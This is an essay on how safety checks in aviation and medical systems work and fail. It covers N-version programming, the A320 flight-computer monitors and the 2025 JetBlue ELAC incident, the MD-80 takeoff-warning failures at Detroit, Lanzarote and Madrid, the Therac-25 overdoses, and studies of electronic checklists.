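Avizienis and others objected that the experiment had not followed the rules of N-version programming closely enough. They argued that students without industrial experience had written a small program with too little development discipline and testing, and that professional teams would have removed many of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had claimed only that nobody could calculate the reliability of several versions by assuming that they failed independently. They had not concluded that using several versions was useless.

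That reply holds up, because better discipline does not make every input equally hard. The criticisms do affect how large an effect to expect in industry, where the students' figures may be a poor guide. A later NASA-sponsored experiment, with 20 versions from teams at four universities, also found more joint failures than if the versions had failed independently. Majority votes among Knight and Leveson's programs still failed much less often, on average, than one program alone. Diversity helps, but it is hard to predict how much, and the same uncertainty applies when one language model checks another.

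### How the A320's flight computers check themselves

The A320 uses different programs as well as duplicate computers. The computers read the sidestick and move the elevators, which pitch the nose up and down, and the ailerons, which roll the aircraft. The stick has no mechanical link to these surfaces. *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft* (Briere, Favre and Traverse, 2001) describes the original design, which has two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) and three spoiler and elevator computers (SECs). One working computer of the five is enough to fly the aircraft safely.

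Each computer contains a control channel and a monitor channel, with separate processors, memory, power supplies and software. The check runs in four steps:

1. The control channel calculates a command and moves the surface.
2. The monitor channel makes its own calculation of where the surface should be and compares it with the surface's measured position.
3. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the computer waits to see whether it lasts.
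4. If it does, the computer disconnects its own outputs, and the computer next in priority takes over.

This check compares the result with the command, which the indicator light at Three Mile Island did not do. The third step includes a wait because healthy channels never agree exactly. Sensors are slightly inaccurate, and the two processors run slightly out of step. A tight threshold or a short wait would make the computer disconnect when nothing was wrong, but looser settings would let a false command move the elevator further before anything stopped it. The designers accepted that some errors would be too small or too brief to detect, and assessed how those could affect the aircraft's handling and structure.

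A monitor channel can also fail in a way that leaves it permanently silent, and nobody would notice until the control channel failed as well. Each computer tests itself when the aircraft's power comes on, at least once a day, to limit how long such a failure can go undetected.

Airbus had separate teams develop the ELAC and the SEC around different microprocessors to guard against common-cause failures. Each channel of each type also had different software, so the aircraft carried four programs, although Briere and colleagues said one would have been enough to do the work. They considered the difference between computer types fundamental, but the two ELACs are the same type.

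### JetBlue 1230, October 2025

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 was cruising in smooth air at 35,000 feet over the Gulf of Mexico when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. It lost about 100 feet. Of the 124 people on board, four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These facts come from the NTSB's preliminary account, which the independent search site NTSB Reports reproduces.

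JetBlue's fault report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, recorded a pitch fault in ELAC 2 and, based on flight recorder data, identified that computer as the cause. The autopilot stayed on throughout. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from France's accident investigation bureau, BEA, adds that the movement lasted four or five seconds and probably happened while one ELAC was handing over to the other.

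The NTSB has not determined the cause. In its latest account, a preliminary report released in January 2026, it notes only that Airbus had identified a concern with the ELAC's software design as a possible contributing factor. Investigators sent the ELACs to their manufacturer, Thales, for examination.

Airbus (2025) was more definite in public, announcing on 28 November that analysis of the event had shown that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The same day, Airbus alerted airlines in *ATA 27* (2025) that the weakness was in one type of ELAC running software version L104, and told them to return both ELACs to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight. In the worst case, an elevator movement could overload the aircraft's structure. In December, Airbus (2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected and fewer than 100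 still had to be modified. In the United States, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 aircraft but estimated that only about 550 might need the change, at three hours' work each.

Radiation can do this kind of damage because a single high-energy particle can change a 0 to a 1 in a computer's memory or processor, which engineers call a single event upset. But there was no solar storm on the day. In the University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025), two professors at the Surrey Space Centre found Airbus's reference to "intense" radiation puzzling, because levels on 30 October were normal for that altitude. According to SIDC, Airbus tested several explanations on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out all but a single event upset, which could have been caused by one of the cosmic rays from outside the solar system that strike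 aircraft every day. This fits the known facts better than a solar flare does, though how convincing the simulator tests are depends on how complete Airbus's list of explanations was.

A solar storm on 11 November, before the recall, briefly raised radiation at cruising altitude to nearly ten times its normal level. According to the European Space Agency's *When the Sun disrupts aviation*, no major effects on aviation had been reported. This is only weak evidence against Airbus's explanation, because an hour at ten times the normal level exposes an aircraft to no more radiation than ten ordinary hours, and a particle must hit the right part of the right computer to have an effect.

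Three passengers have sued JetBlue, Airbus and Thales. According to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, their complaint alleges that JetBlue knew of a recurring fault during ELAC handovers, and their lawyers note that the French experts cited a handover and not radiation. The French notice is weak support for the lawyers' argument because it only relays preliminary information from the American authorities. The two explanations are also compatible. A particle could have corrupted a command in ELAC 2, the monitor channel could have detected the error after a delay, and the handover could have followed. Or the handover itself could have gone wrong. The public evidence does not show which happened.

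Two days after the recall, the safety engineer Brian Jepson asked why a single upset could move the elevator at all. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* (2025), he pointed out that redundant hardware is the usual protection against this kind of event. A particle that strikes one channel should leave the other intact, and a comparison between them should catch the difference.

According to Airbus's alert, earlier software on the same hardware was not vulnerable. Particles must have been striking those computers too, so something in the older software must have prevented or contained the effect. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, guesses that L104 added a function that the other channel did not cross-check, and that the software did not protect its critical data well enough. The landing gear software he had worked on for the Airbus A380 kept three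 copies of each critical value, one with every bit inverted, so that it could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from the others. If he is right about L104, the other channel was working but had nothing to compare. Airbus has not published the details that would confirm this.

The European regulator has been more cautious than Airbus about the cause. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency order in July 2026. It still describes the ELAC malfunction only as a possible contributing factor and does not mention radiation. It keeps the ban on L104 for the affected aircraft and allows airlines to install other approved ELACs as well as those with L103+.

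## Checks that were switched off or skipped without anyone knowing

A check cannot report a fault if it has no power, if something has disarmed it or if the software never runs it. If silence is also the signal that all is well, nobody notices that the check isn't working, as with a broken landing gear horn. The disagreement alert that was inactive on most 737 MAX aircraft was a check of this kind, and so was the takeoff configuration warning on the McDonnell Douglas MD-80 series, a family of twin-engined airliners. On three MD-80 takeoffs between 1987 and 2008, the crew had not set the wings for takeoff and the warning stayed silent. Two of those takeoffs ended in crashes that killed 310 people in total.

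### The takeoff configuration warning

An airliner needs extra lift to leave the ground at a normal speed. It gets this from flaps, which extend from the back edge of the wings, and slats, which extend from the front. On the MD-80 one lever moves both.

The takeoff warning sounds only when the aircraft is on the ground, the throttles are well forward, and something is in the wrong position for takeoff. *Report A-032/2008* (2011), by Spain's civil aviation accident commission (CIAIAC), lists seven items that can set it off: the flaps, slats, spoilers, stabiliser, parking brake, automatic brakes and automatic spoilers. A horn sounds, and a recorded voice names the item.

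Before takeoff, the crew dial the planned flap angle into a small mechanical calculator between the seats. The flap warning compares that number with the position of the flap lever and does not measure the flaps themselves. The slats have their own position sensors, so the alarm would still sound if the crew moved the lever and neither the slats nor the flaps responded.

The takeoff warning uses throttle position as a proxy for the intention to take off. FAA's *Northwest Airlines Flight 255, N312RC*, a page of lessons from the Detroit accident described below, gives the original threshold as a third of the throttle's travel. A similar proxy failed on a Pan American Boeing 707 at Anchorage in December 1968. In the very cold air, the engines reached takeoff power before the throttles reached the switch that armed the warning, so it did not sound. The crew took off with the flaps up, and all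 three died.

The warning also has to be off in flight, when forward throttles and retracted flaps are normal. When a switch on the nose gear detects the aircraft's weight, it sends current to a relay called R2-5, which connects the warning. Without that current, the relay returns to its flight position and disconnects the warning, so a broken connection turns it off too. With the opposite default, the same fault could have made the alarm sound throughout the flight.

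The crew test the warning by pushing the throttles forward at the gate with the flaps still up. This should sound the horn and make the voice run through its list, so silence means a fault.

Some Northwest pilots used the same throttle movement as a weaker check. According to NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988), they advanced a throttle while taxiing, after setting the flaps, and took silence to mean that the aircraft was ready. They had good reason to check early, because a slightly wrong stabiliser setting could otherwise set off the alarm on the runway and force them to abandon the takeoff. But the alarm would also have stayed silent if it wasn't working.

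### Detroit, 1987

Northwest Airlines flight 255 took off from Detroit on 16 August 1987 with its flaps and slats retracted. It left the ground late, rolled from side to side, hit a light pole half a mile beyond the runway and crashed onto a road, killing 154 of the 155 people on board and two on the ground.

The flaps were the first item on the taxi checklist, and both pilots were supposed to read out the setting, but they never ran that checklist. The airport had just changed runways, and when the first officer would normally have lowered the flaps, he was copying down new airport information and working out whether the aircraft was light enough for the shorter runway. In December 1986 the airline, with FAA approval, had completed a change of procedure by removing the flaps from the checklist used just before takeoff. After that, a crew who missed the taxi checklist had no later checklist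 that covered the flaps.

The investigators used the stall warning on the cockpit recording to work out why the takeoff warning was silent. The aircraft had two stall-warning voices on separate power supplies, which normally sounded together with a slight echo, but only one is audible on the recording. The missing voice shared a power supply with the takeoff warning. The warning unit had survived the crash almost undamaged, and it worked when investigators fitted it to another aircraft. The crashed aircraft's electrical system had been live, so the remaining explanation was the circuit breaker between that system and the warning unit, known as P-40.

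The NTSB could not determine why the breaker had passed no current, and it considered three explanations:

- Someone might have opened it to stop a nuisance alarm. The recording contained no such alarm, and there was no evidence that anyone had touched the breaker.
- A brief overload might have tripped it without the crew noticing. It was behind the captain's seat, and the first officer checked the breaker panels there in under two seconds.
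- It might have looked closed without conducting. Investigators tested 19 breakers from the same position or its neighbours on other Northwest aircraft, and three failed in this way.

The warning unit had a fail light, which the manufacturer had installed to help mechanics decide whether to replace the unit. The light responded to faults inside the unit but not to a loss of incoming power. The FAA approved a safety analysis that wrongly described it as responding to both. An FAA engineer testified that the agency would have approved the design anyway "because it's a non-essential system", since pilots had other ways of checking the aircraft. That reasoning relies on the crew as the backup for the warning, although the warning is useful only when the crew has already made a mistake.

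The silence may also have misled the pilots once they were in the air. They had heard repeated reports of wind shear, and the NTSB thought they probably mistook the stall warnings for signs of it, because the silent takeoff warning had strengthened their belief that the flaps were set. The wind shear procedure left the flaps where they were, while the stall procedure would have extended them. The NTSB calculated that if the pilots had promptly followed the stall procedure, the plane would have cleared the pole by about 350 feet.

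Northwest required crews to test the warning when they took over an aircraft or after an overnight stop, but not before every flight. Two weeks after the accident, McDonnell Douglas recommended a test before every departure. Such a test at the Detroit gate would have had a good chance of catching the fault. A pilot riding in the cockpit had heard the warning voice as the aircraft left the runway at Saginaw, about two hours before the fatal takeoff, so the warning lost power during those two hours. The test would have missed the fault only if the breaker opened while the aircraft was taxiing.

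The NTSB also asked the FAA to make the fail light respond to a loss of power. The FAA instead changed how the warning was armed. From 1990 it armed only when both throttles were forward, whereas one had been enough before. Crews taxiing on one engine had been setting off the alarm, and the FAA wanted to remove their reason for pulling the breaker. The NTSB accepted the change, but it addressed only one of the three explanations. A breaker that tripped or failed to conduct could still disable the warning without turning on the fail light. The change also meant that one failed throttle switch could disable the warning, whereas previously both had to fail.

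### Lanzarote, 2007

Twenty years later, the takeoff warning on an MD-83 belonging to MAP, an Austrian charter airline, had power but did not sound because the aircraft's circuits indicated that it was already flying. CIAIAC's *Report IN-022/2007* (2009) describes the failure.

On the night of 4 June 2007, mechanics in Madrid tested the aircraft's strobe lights, which work only in flight. To make them flash on the ground, the mechanics opened circuit breaker K-33, which put the ground-sensing relays in their flight position. They forgot to close it afterwards. The flight data recorder normally stays off while the aircraft is parked with its engines stopped, but that morning it started as soon as the power came on, which confirms that the breaker was still open.

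Mechanics had made the same mistake the night before. The next crew to fly the aircraft saw several cockpit warnings and returned to the stand, where mechanics closed the breaker. The mechanics recorded a damaged wire in the logbook, but later told investigators they had found no damage and had written the entry to explain the delay. The logbook therefore gave the next shift no reason to take more care with the breaker.

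MAP's checklists required crews to check the circuit breakers and test the takeoff warning before the first flight of the day and again at each normal stop. The crew on 5 June did not test the warning at Madrid or at Lanzarote. Looking at the breakers might not have helped, because the white band that shows when K-33 is open had turned grey from constant handling. The crew saw the same cockpit warnings that their colleagues had seen the day before, tried to reset them and carried on. During the takeoff from Madrid, the automatic throttle pulled the levers back because a heated temperature probe was giving it a false reading. The pilots pushed the levers forward by hand and reached Lanzarote without further trouble. If the next takeoff had also ended safely, probably no one would have investigated the failed takeoff warning.

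At Lanzarote, an aircraft's crew forgot to set the flaps for takeoff. The captain did not call for the checklists, so the copilot worked through them from memory while distracted by radio conversations. The aircraft stalled just after takeoff and rolled 63 degrees to the right and 60 to the left before the crew regained control. None of the 146 people on board were hurt.

Boeing, which had taken over McDonnell Douglas, rewrote its maintenance instructions so that mechanics would put a safety tag on the open breaker. It also removed a line about checking external lights from the routine service check, because mechanics could have read it as including the strobes. MAP gave its crews the detailed checklists they had never received and taught them to recognise the signs of an open K-33. The rule on how often to test the takeoff warning was already strict enough, but this crew had not followed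 it.

### Madrid, 2008

On 20 August 2008, the crew of Spanair flight 5022, an MD-82 bound from Madrid for Gran Canaria, gave up a first attempt to depart because the probe that measures outside air temperature was reading far too high (Lacagnina, 2012, *Lift Deficit*). The probe's heater, which keeps ice off in flight, was running on the ground. Mechanics disconnected the heater and released the aircraft without finding out why it had been on (*Conclusiones Spanair Congreso 21 04 2021*, 2021).

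When the pilots taxied out again, they skipped checklist items and did not extend the flaps and slats. A later check should have revealed this, but the copilot reported both as normal although they were retracted, according to La Voz de Lanzarote's *One year since the accident that took the lives of 154 people*. The takeoff warning did not sound. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 154 of the 172 people on board.

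The hot probe may have been a symptom of the fault that disabled the warning. The R2-5 relay controls both systems. In its flight position it powers the heater and disconnects the warning, so a relay stuck there would explain everything the crew and mechanics saw. GCS Safety's *Safety Sense* (2020) reports that investigators found many earlier cases in the worldwide MD-80 fleet where the takeoff warning failed along with a fault in the probe heating. In tests on a similar aircraft in Washington, investigators opened the K-33 breaker and saw the same two symptoms, but also others, including a red stall-system light and a faster idle on the left engine. A fault in R2-5 alone could cause the first two symptoms without the others.

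The relay was examined three times between June 2009 and March 2011, but CIAIAC still could not reliably establish why the warning had failed. In a letter on the Flight Safety Foundation's website, a reader argues that the relay must have disconnected the warning, because the heater could only have been on if the relay was in its flight position, which cuts off the warning. The argument is strong, but one pair of contacts in a relay can stick while the others move. The heater could then have stayed on while the warning still had power, and a second fault would be needed to explain why it didn't sound. A single stuck relay is the simpler explanation and probably the right one.

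The mechanics had relied on the minimum equipment list, which sets out what an aircraft may fly without. According to GCS Safety, the list did not require anyone to test the takeoff warning before releasing an aircraft with its probe heater out of action. The procedure suited a broken heater, but this one worked and something else was turning it on at the wrong time. Disconnecting it stopped the unwanted heating but did not fix the cause. CIAIAC recommended that the European regulator, EASA, clarify whether mechanics must find the source of a malfunction before they use the list.

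The MD-82 was certified in 1981 with its takeoff warning in the lowest of four hazard classes. The manufacturer's analysis allowed the aircraft to fly with the warning not working, although Northwest's rules did not. After the Detroit crash, the FAA issued guidance on certifying takeoff warnings, but such guidance does not by itself change the status of a system already in service.

Some airlines had also stopped following the 1987 advice to test before every flight. The NTSB's 1988 report is inconsistent about how many airlines adopted it, giving "all" in one place and "some" in another. A notice reproduced in the forum thread *Spanair accident at Madrid* states that some were testing less often by 2008, and Euroresidentes' *Spanair did not apply routine safety checks on warning systems before each* includes Spanair among them. EASA then made the test compulsory before every flight. If the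 relay was already stuck when the probe overheated, a test before the second departure would probably have revealed the fault.

| | Detroit, 1987 | Lanzarote, 2007 | Madrid, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the warning was off | No power through breaker P-40, cause unknown | Breaker K-33 left open | Probably a stuck relay, not proved |
| Visible signs of the fault | None known | Several cockpit warnings | Probe heater on while on the ground |
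| Test required at the time | When a crew took over the aircraft or after an overnight stop | Before the first flight and at each stop, but the crew skipped it | Less often than every flight |
| Test required afterwards | Before every flight, as advice | No change | Before every flight, as a rule |

### How long a dead warning stays hidden

The longer the interval between tests, the longer a latent failure is likely to last. If the warning has a failure rate λ and is tested at intervals of T, the chance that it fails during one interval is about λT. A failure is as likely to happen early in the interval as late, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the interval. The warning's average unavailability, the share of time it isn't working, is therefore about λT/2.

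If the warning fails once in 10,000 hours, testing it every 10 hours gives an unavailability of 0.05%, and testing it every 1,000 hours gives about 5%. The exact value for the second case is 4.8%, which the formula slightly overstates because it is most accurate when λT is small.

A takeoff warning needs to work only at takeoff, so it matters when the crew test it as well as how often. If they test it at the gate and take off 15 minutes later, the chance that it has failed since the test is 0.0025%. If they test it only in the morning, the chance that it has failed by a takeoff nine hours later is 0.09%, or 36 times as high.

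An accident also requires the crew to forget the flaps. If crews do that on one takeoff in 100,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, and the check is unavailable 0.05% of the time, both failures will coincide on about one takeoff in 200 million. If the check is unavailable 5% of the time, they will coincide on about one in two million.

Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the crew's mistake and the failure of the warning are unrelated. At Lanzarote they were related, because the crew did not use their checklists and so neither tested the warning nor extended the flaps. They may have been related at Madrid too. If the relay caused the hot probe, the fault that disabled the warning also made the aircraft return to the stand, which interrupted the crew's preparations. CIAIAC listed poor teamwork in handling such interruptions as a contributing factor.

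The formula also leaves out failures that testing causes. Boeing intended mechanics to test the strobe lights every 450 flight hours, but MAP's mechanics tested them at least every three days and sometimes daily. Each extra test was another chance to leave the takeoff warning disconnected.

### The Therac-25

Regular testing works for a part that fails and stays failed, but it is much less useful when software skips a check only occasionally. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, whose 1993 investigation of the accidents is the best known, traced the last overdose to a one-byte counter.

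The machine had a turntable that moved different equipment into the path of the beam. For X-ray treatment, it held a metal target and a filter that spread the radiation out. For lining up the patient, it held a mirror and an ordinary lamp, which gave no protection if the beam came on. The software was supposed to check the turntable's position before treatment, and it did so in these steps:

1. While the operator prepared the machine, a set-up routine ran over and over, adding one to the counter each time.
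2. If the counter held anything other than zero, the program checked the turntable.
3. One byte can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255, so adding one to 255 returned the counter to zero.
4. On that pass, the program skipped the check and went on as if the turntable were in the right place.

In January 1987 an operator in Yakima, Washington, pressed the "set" button just as the counter reached zero, while the turntable was still in the position for lining up the patient. The beam came on at full strength with no target or filter in its path. The patient later died of complications from the overdose.

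A daily test would almost certainly have missed this fault, since the check worked on 255 passes out of 256. Someone who deliberately left the turntable in the wrong position and pressed the button at random moments would need nearly 180 attempts for an even chance of seeing the check fail. AECL fixed the fault by making the routine set the variable to a fixed nonzero number instead of adding one to it.

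Earlier models had not depended on software in this way. The Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and separate protective circuits that kept the beam off if the machine was not set up safely. AECL left some of these out of the Therac-25 and relied more on the computer. A physicist in Chicago later found that the Therac-20's software contained another Therac-25 bug, one that had led to fatal overdoses in Texas. On the older machine it only blew fuses. Because the Therac-20's interlocks could prevent harm when its software failed, its good safety record was poor evidence that the software the two machines partly shared was safe.

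## Electronic checklists that sense whether a step was done

Before the crash at Madrid, the copilot reported the flaps and slats as normal although they were retracted. A paper checklist cannot catch a mistake like that because it has no connection to the aircraft. At most airlines, pilots set up the aircraft from memory and then read the list to confirm what they did, so the check depends on how carefully they look at each control. Some airliners now have an on-screen checklist connected to sensors, and certain items are marked as done only when the sensor data match.

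### The Boeing 777 checklist, line by line

Boeing began work on electronic checklists in the 1980s, after research showed that errors with paper checklists had contributed to a substantial number of accidents. The version it built for the 777 is the best documented. *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists* (Boorman, 2001), a Boeing paper, lists 15 kinds of error that crews make with paper checklists and the feature of the electronic checklist that deals with each.

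A line on the checklist gives an item and the state it should be in, such as "FLAPS...SET" or "BRIEFING...COMPLETED". The flaps line is a sensed item, which turns green when the aircraft's data show that the crew has completed it. No sensor can detect whether two pilots have held a briefing, so that line is unsensed and a pilot has to mark it as done with a cursor control. A crew preparing for takeoff works through the list like this:

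1. A pilot opens the checklist display, which always shows the next routine checklist in the sequence that the crew has not completed.
2. Sensed items that are already in the right state appear in green.
3. A box surrounds the first incomplete line. If the pilots skip a line, the box returns to it.
4. The pilots carry out any sensed item that is not green, and mark the unsensed ones themselves.
5. When every line is complete, the screen displays "CHECKLIST COMPLETE".

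The computer keeps the crew's place in the checklist if they are interrupted, whereas a pilot who returns to a paper list after a radio call has to remember which line came next.

The "complete" message means that the aircraft's data matched the list for the sensed lines, but only that a pilot marked the others as done. A crew that marked the briefing as done without holding one would see the same message as a crew that had held it.

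The 777 also has checklists for faults. When a fault message appears, the computer puts the matching checklist in a queue, and an amber "NON-NORMAL" indication warns the crew if they leave it unfinished. Where the procedure divides, the box moves down the correct branch and the other branch turns cyan. Some steps have to wait until later in the flight, and the computer adds those to the approach or landing checklist.

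One of the 15 errors is still possible. A crew can forget every checklist for a phase of flight, for example by taking off without opening the display. The missed list will appear the next time someone opens it, but the aircraft may already be in the air. If a crew skips one list and opens the next, as the crew of Northwest 255 did at Detroit, the 777 shows the skipped list first. This would have helped less at Lanzarote, where the copilot recited the items from memory and might never have opened the display.

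### What a green line measures

A green line on an electronic checklist can mean that the equipment has responded or only that someone has moved a switch. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance on the Design, Presentation and Use of Electronic Checklists* (2000) distinguishes three sources of information: the state of the aircraft system, the position of the switch and the pilot's own input to the checklist. The FAA, in its guidance, calls an item "closed loop" if the computer can detect whether it is complete. The term covers both system state and switch position, so it does not show whether a sensor is measuring the actual state or the commanded one.

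Boorman writes that the 777's electronic checklist senses the position of many switches and selectors on the flight deck. For the flaps, he writes, it senses the surfaces themselves, and the line stays incomplete until the flaps and slats have reached the planned takeoff position. A line that senses only a pump's switch has the same weakness as the indicator light at Three Mile Island, though the 777's designers had reasons to accept it.

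One reason to sense the switch instead of the system's response is delay. According to the UK Civil Aviation Authority, some systems respond slowly, so a pilot might operate a control, see that the checklist line has not changed and operate it again, which could undo the first action. Another reason is that some designers regard the checklist as a memory aid and rely on the separate warning system to report equipment that fails to respond.

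That division of labour works if pilots know about it and the warning system is running. A pilot who thinks a green line means the pump is delivering pressure might not look at the pressure gauge. The UK Civil Aviation Authority recommends teaching crews which items the checklist senses and whether the information comes from the aircraft system or from the switch. Pilots then have to remember this distinction, because the green colour does not show it.

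### How often crews get checklists wrong

In 2010 NASA's Key Dismukes and airline pilot Ben Berman published observations of crews on 60 flights at three airlines. According to Veillette (2012), *Give E-Checklists an A+*, an article for business pilots, the crews made an average of 3.2 checklist errors per flight, and one crew made 14. Most often, they left out an item or put it off and then forgot it. Many of the errors involved paper lists, which some crews found so slow and awkward that they worked from memory instead.

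Veillette also cites a 2004 analysis of more than 7,000 flights, in which observers recorded checklist errors on only 18%. The NASA errors must have affected a larger share of the 60 flights, however they were distributed. The two teams probably counted different things as errors, so neither figure reliably measures how often crews miss something important. Both show that trained crews make these mistakes on ordinary flights, where nearly all of them do no harm.

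Letting people tick items off appears to reduce errors even without sensors. Alan Swain, a human reliability researcher at Sandia National Laboratories, estimated for nuclear plants that people make an error on one item in 100 if the checklist has no way of marking progress, and on three in 1,000 if it has one. If errors on different items are independent, the chance of at least one error on a ten-item list is 9.6% without marking and 3% with it. Veillette, citing an article by Boorman, also reports that a simulator study found 46% fewer errors with electronic checklists than with paper.

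Many pilots who had an electronic checklist told Veillette that they preferred paper. On some aircraft, the checklist took up a small screen that they wanted to use for terrain and other traffic. On others, the screen showed the manufacturer's checklist instead of the one the FAA had approved for their company, so they weren't allowed to use it. Boeing had anticipated this second problem. *Design of the Electronic Checklist on the Boeing 777 Flight Deck* (1995) describes the system as the first in the world that airlines could modify themselves.

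### Boeing's estimate of the accidents prevented

Boorman wanted stronger evidence than the good reports from the 777's first five years in service. He searched for accidents between late 1978 and 2001 that involved large Western-built jets with two-pilot crews. He found several hundred and chose 81 in which checklist errors might have played a part.

One of them happened at Houston in February 1996. The captain of a Continental Airlines DC-9 skipped the line that sets the hydraulic pumps to high pressure, so neither the flaps nor the landing gear extended normally. Warnings sounded, but the pilots were too busy controlling the aircraft to work out what they meant. They passed 500 feet at 216 knots, far above the normal speed, and landed with the wheels up. Everyone got out safely. On an electronic list, the box would have stayed on the hydraulics line, and Boorman concluded that the accident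 would never have started.

Two Boeing employees reviewed the accidents together. One trained airline pilots to use the 777 checklist, and the other was an expert in its design. For each accident, they estimated the probability that a checklist error had occurred and the probability that an electronic checklist would have prevented the accident, given that error. They set the first probability at 1 if the report clearly documented an error, between 0.40 and 0.75 if an error was only probable, and 0 if another explanation was equally plausible. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the chance of a "save". An accident with a 0.6 probability of a checklist error and a 0.5 probability of prevention counts as 0.3 of a save.

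They did this for three designs and added up the results:

| Design | What it does | Expected saves | Share of the 81 accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-integrated | Keeps the crew's place but senses nothing | 8.3 | 10% |
| Integrated, as on the 777 | Also senses items and selects checklists for faults | 15.2 | 19% |
| Integrated with alerting | Also warns the crew if they have not completed the takeoff or landing checklist | 19.5 | 24% |

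Only the second design existed. The third would address the one error still possible on the 777, and the analysts credited it with preventing another 4.3 accidents. By their estimates, the second design prevents 6.9 more accidents than the first, but this difference does not isolate the value of sensing, because the second design also selects the right checklist for a fault.

Boorman acknowledged that the evaluators were not unbiased, that they sometimes worked from incomplete accident data, and that nobody had tested their estimates by experiment. He also didn't compare the checklist with other remedies, such as better training or changes to the aircraft. That omission matters most for the takeoff accidents, because a working configuration warning would also have prevented some of them. But he may have undercounted the relevant accidents, since he expected that his search had missed some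 with checklist errors and he had excluded aircraft with three-person crews.

The method also has a limit that studying more accidents or using neutral judges would not remove. It covers only accidents that happened without an electronic checklist and estimates which ones the checklist would have prevented, so it cannot find accidents that the checklist might cause, for instance because a crew trusted a green line and did not look at the controls. The totals therefore estimate the benefit before subtracting any harm. Boeing had set out to avoid introducing new kinds of error, but experiments and service records are needed to tell whether it succeeded.

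### The NASA simulator experiment

NASA researchers had already tested for that kind of harm in a simulator at Ames Research Center. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, compared two electronic designs with paper and reported evidence of a possible drawback to letting the computer monitor every step. *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications* (Segal, 1994), which reused the video recordings to study how the pilots communicated, gives the fullest description of the experiment.

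The researchers randomly assigned twelve two-pilot crews from one major US airline to three types of checklist, four crews to each, and gave them a day of training. The paper crews read from a printed card. With the manual version, crews had to touch each line on a screen to acknowledge it. The computer verified the item only after that, and turned the line amber if the item was incomplete. With the automatic version, the computer scanned the whole list as soon as the crew opened it and displayed completed items in green. The computer could sense about 70% of the items, and the pilots dealt with the rest.

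On the last flight, the crews had just taken off from San Francisco when a fire warning came on for nine seconds. Another aircraft reported hitting birds. Both engines lost performance, but the right one was much worse and produced very little thrust. The crews could hear a low vibration. They had to decide whether to shut an engine down while they returned to land.

Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) examined those decisions in *Electronic Checklists*. According to Segal, they treated a shutdown as the wrong response, and found that one of the four paper crews and five of the eight electronic crews shut down an engine. Segal describes the mistake in one place as shutting down the left engine, the less damaged one, and in another as shutting down either engine. He also reports that one automatic crew restarted its engine immediately.

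| | Paper | Manual | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crews | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Crews that shut down an engine | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Observer's rating for communication and decisions (out of 5) | 3.88 | 3.83 | 4.3 |
| Observer's rating for managing workload | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.75 |
| Observer's rating for checklists, procedures and handling | 3.7 | 3.6 | 4.2 |

Mosier and colleagues concluded that a checklist can discourage crews from gathering information if it encourages them to rely on the state it shows instead of the system itself. They found that crews discussed fewer pieces of information as the checklists became more automatic. Crews who worked from memory raised a similar concern, so the researchers thought that anything that made a procedure more automatic could have this effect, not just the computer.

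The explanation is plausible, because sensing that a step was done does not test whether it was the right step. If a crew shuts down the better engine, the "engine off" line will correctly turn green. The checklist compares the state of the aircraft with the procedure, but the crew must still read the engine instruments to choose the right procedure and the right engine.

The numbers are too small to establish this. Segal notes that Mosier did not test the findings rigorously for statistical significance, but the published counts allow a simple test. If the type of checklist made no difference and six of the 12 crews would have shut down an engine anyway, random assignment would put one or none of those six in the paper group about 27% of the time. A result this likely to occur by chance justifies repeating the experiment with more crews, but it is a weak basis for rejecting electronic checklists.

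Segal also questioned whether shutting down an engine was a good measure of performance. The birds struck just after takeoff, and many training programmes teach pilots to land quickly and deal with the problem on the ground. Five of the six crews that landed soonest had electronic checklists, but eight of the 12 crews had them overall, so chance alone would put about four in any group of six. This evidence for electronic checklists is no stronger than the evidence against them.

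The other measures mostly favoured the automatic version. The automatic crews completed the after-start checklist significantly faster than the other two groups. They also finished the taxi checklist faster than the manual crews, and perhaps faster than the paper crews. A highly experienced pilot who rode in the cockpit gave the automatic crews the highest average ratings for the whole session. But in the ratings for the emergency alone, they had no significant advantage over the paper crews, and the manual crews came last.

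Those ratings may be biased, because the observer could see which checklist each crew was using. Two other pilots rated the recordings independently, but they gave nearly everyone three out of five, so Segal could not use their scores. The ratings and the engine shutdowns may also measure different things, since a crew can communicate calmly, divide the work well and still shut down the wrong engine.

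### What the other pilot sees

Segal's own analysis suggests that electronic checklists may reduce how much pilots monitor each other, a drawback that neither the ratings nor the shutdowns would reveal. In an airliner, one pilot flies while the other works through the checklist, and each is supposed to catch the other's mistakes. Segal measured how often they looked across at each other's checklist display. The flying pilots looked across most with the manual version, where their colleague had to touch the screen for every line. In both electronic groups, they did more than half of their looking across while the other pilot was using the screen.

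A pilot who reaches for a control therefore shows the other pilot what is happening, without either of them speaking. If the computer completes a line by itself, nobody reaches for the screen and the other pilot has less reason to look. The manual version keeps that movement, but it takes time and could distract the pilot who is flying. Segal could not show that the extra looking led crews to catch more errors, because the performance measures were not designed to detect this.

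Although the computer handled most of the items in the automatic version, the pilots running the checklist did not spend significantly less time using the screen than those with the manual version. Segal suspected that they were mainly turning pages and working through menus. Crews with the automatic version also did an unusually large share of their screen work and talking during the emergency, and an unusually small share during the routine checklist. The design seemed to save effort when the crew had plenty of time. Segal wondered whether crews in the emergency were partly discussing the automation itself.

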